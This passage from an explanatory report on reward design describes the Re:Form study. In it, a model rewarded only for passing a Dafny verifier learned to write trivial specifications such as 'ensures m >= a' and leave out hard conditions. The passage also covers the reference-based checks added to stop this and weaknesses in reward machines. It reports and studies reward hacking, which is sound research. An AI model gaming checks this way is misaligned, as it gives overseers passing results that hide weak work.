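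Under OpenAI's interface description, a Python grader can be used either on its own or inside a multigrader, so a customer could skip the outer layer. A rule requiring the multigrader would have to come from the customer's own organisation or from the provider. It would inconvenience users little, which makes it more likely to survive than a ban on Python.

### A verifier satisfied by weak specifications

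Re:Form shows what can go wrong when a model writes the specification and a formal tool checks it. The model received a Dafny program and had to add its specification, consisting mainly of preconditions, which inputs must satisfy, and postconditions, which the results must satisfy. A full specification for a program that returns the larger of two numbers might be:

```
method Larger(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
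  ensures m >= a && m >= b
  ensures m == a || m == b
```

A model could instead write only `ensures m >= a`. This is true of the program, so the verifier accepts it, but it is also true of a program that always returns `a`.

Yan and colleagues first rewarded the model for correct syntax and for passing the verifier. The share of specifications that passed rose sharply, but the share that were at least as strong as a reference specification kept falling. The model had learned to write trivial conditions and leave out those that were hard to verify. Models exploit learned judges by causing wrong verdicts, but this verifier's verdicts were correct. The reward measured only whether a specification was true, but the researchers also wanted it to be informative.

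They then added a reward for passing two further checks against the reference:

- The new precondition must allow every input that the reference allows. Otherwise the model could write a precondition that no input satisfies, and every postcondition would hold automatically.
- For those inputs, the new postcondition must imply the reference's postcondition. `m >= a` fails this check, because with a = 1 and b = 5 it allows the result 1.

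The new reward stopped the decline, although slightly fewer specifications passed the verifier. In the final version, a 14-billion-parameter model produced passing specifications for 14.0% of 300 harder programs, up from 8.3% before reinforcement learning. Models trained this way also sometimes found correct conditions that the reference lacked.

The repair needs a reference specification, and another language model had written most of the references used here. If a reference omits a condition, a new specification can omit it too and still get full marks. Someone writing a reward for a new task usually has no reference.

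Reward machines have the same weakness. A machine that gives a reward of 1 for the first event of any kind and then stops will pass every check in the coffee example that doesn't mention the task. It always finishes, its reward is reachable, and no episode's total reward exceeds 1. Testing it on episodes that must receive no reward, such as delivering mail before coffee, would reveal the error, but someone who knows what the task is for has to list those episodes.
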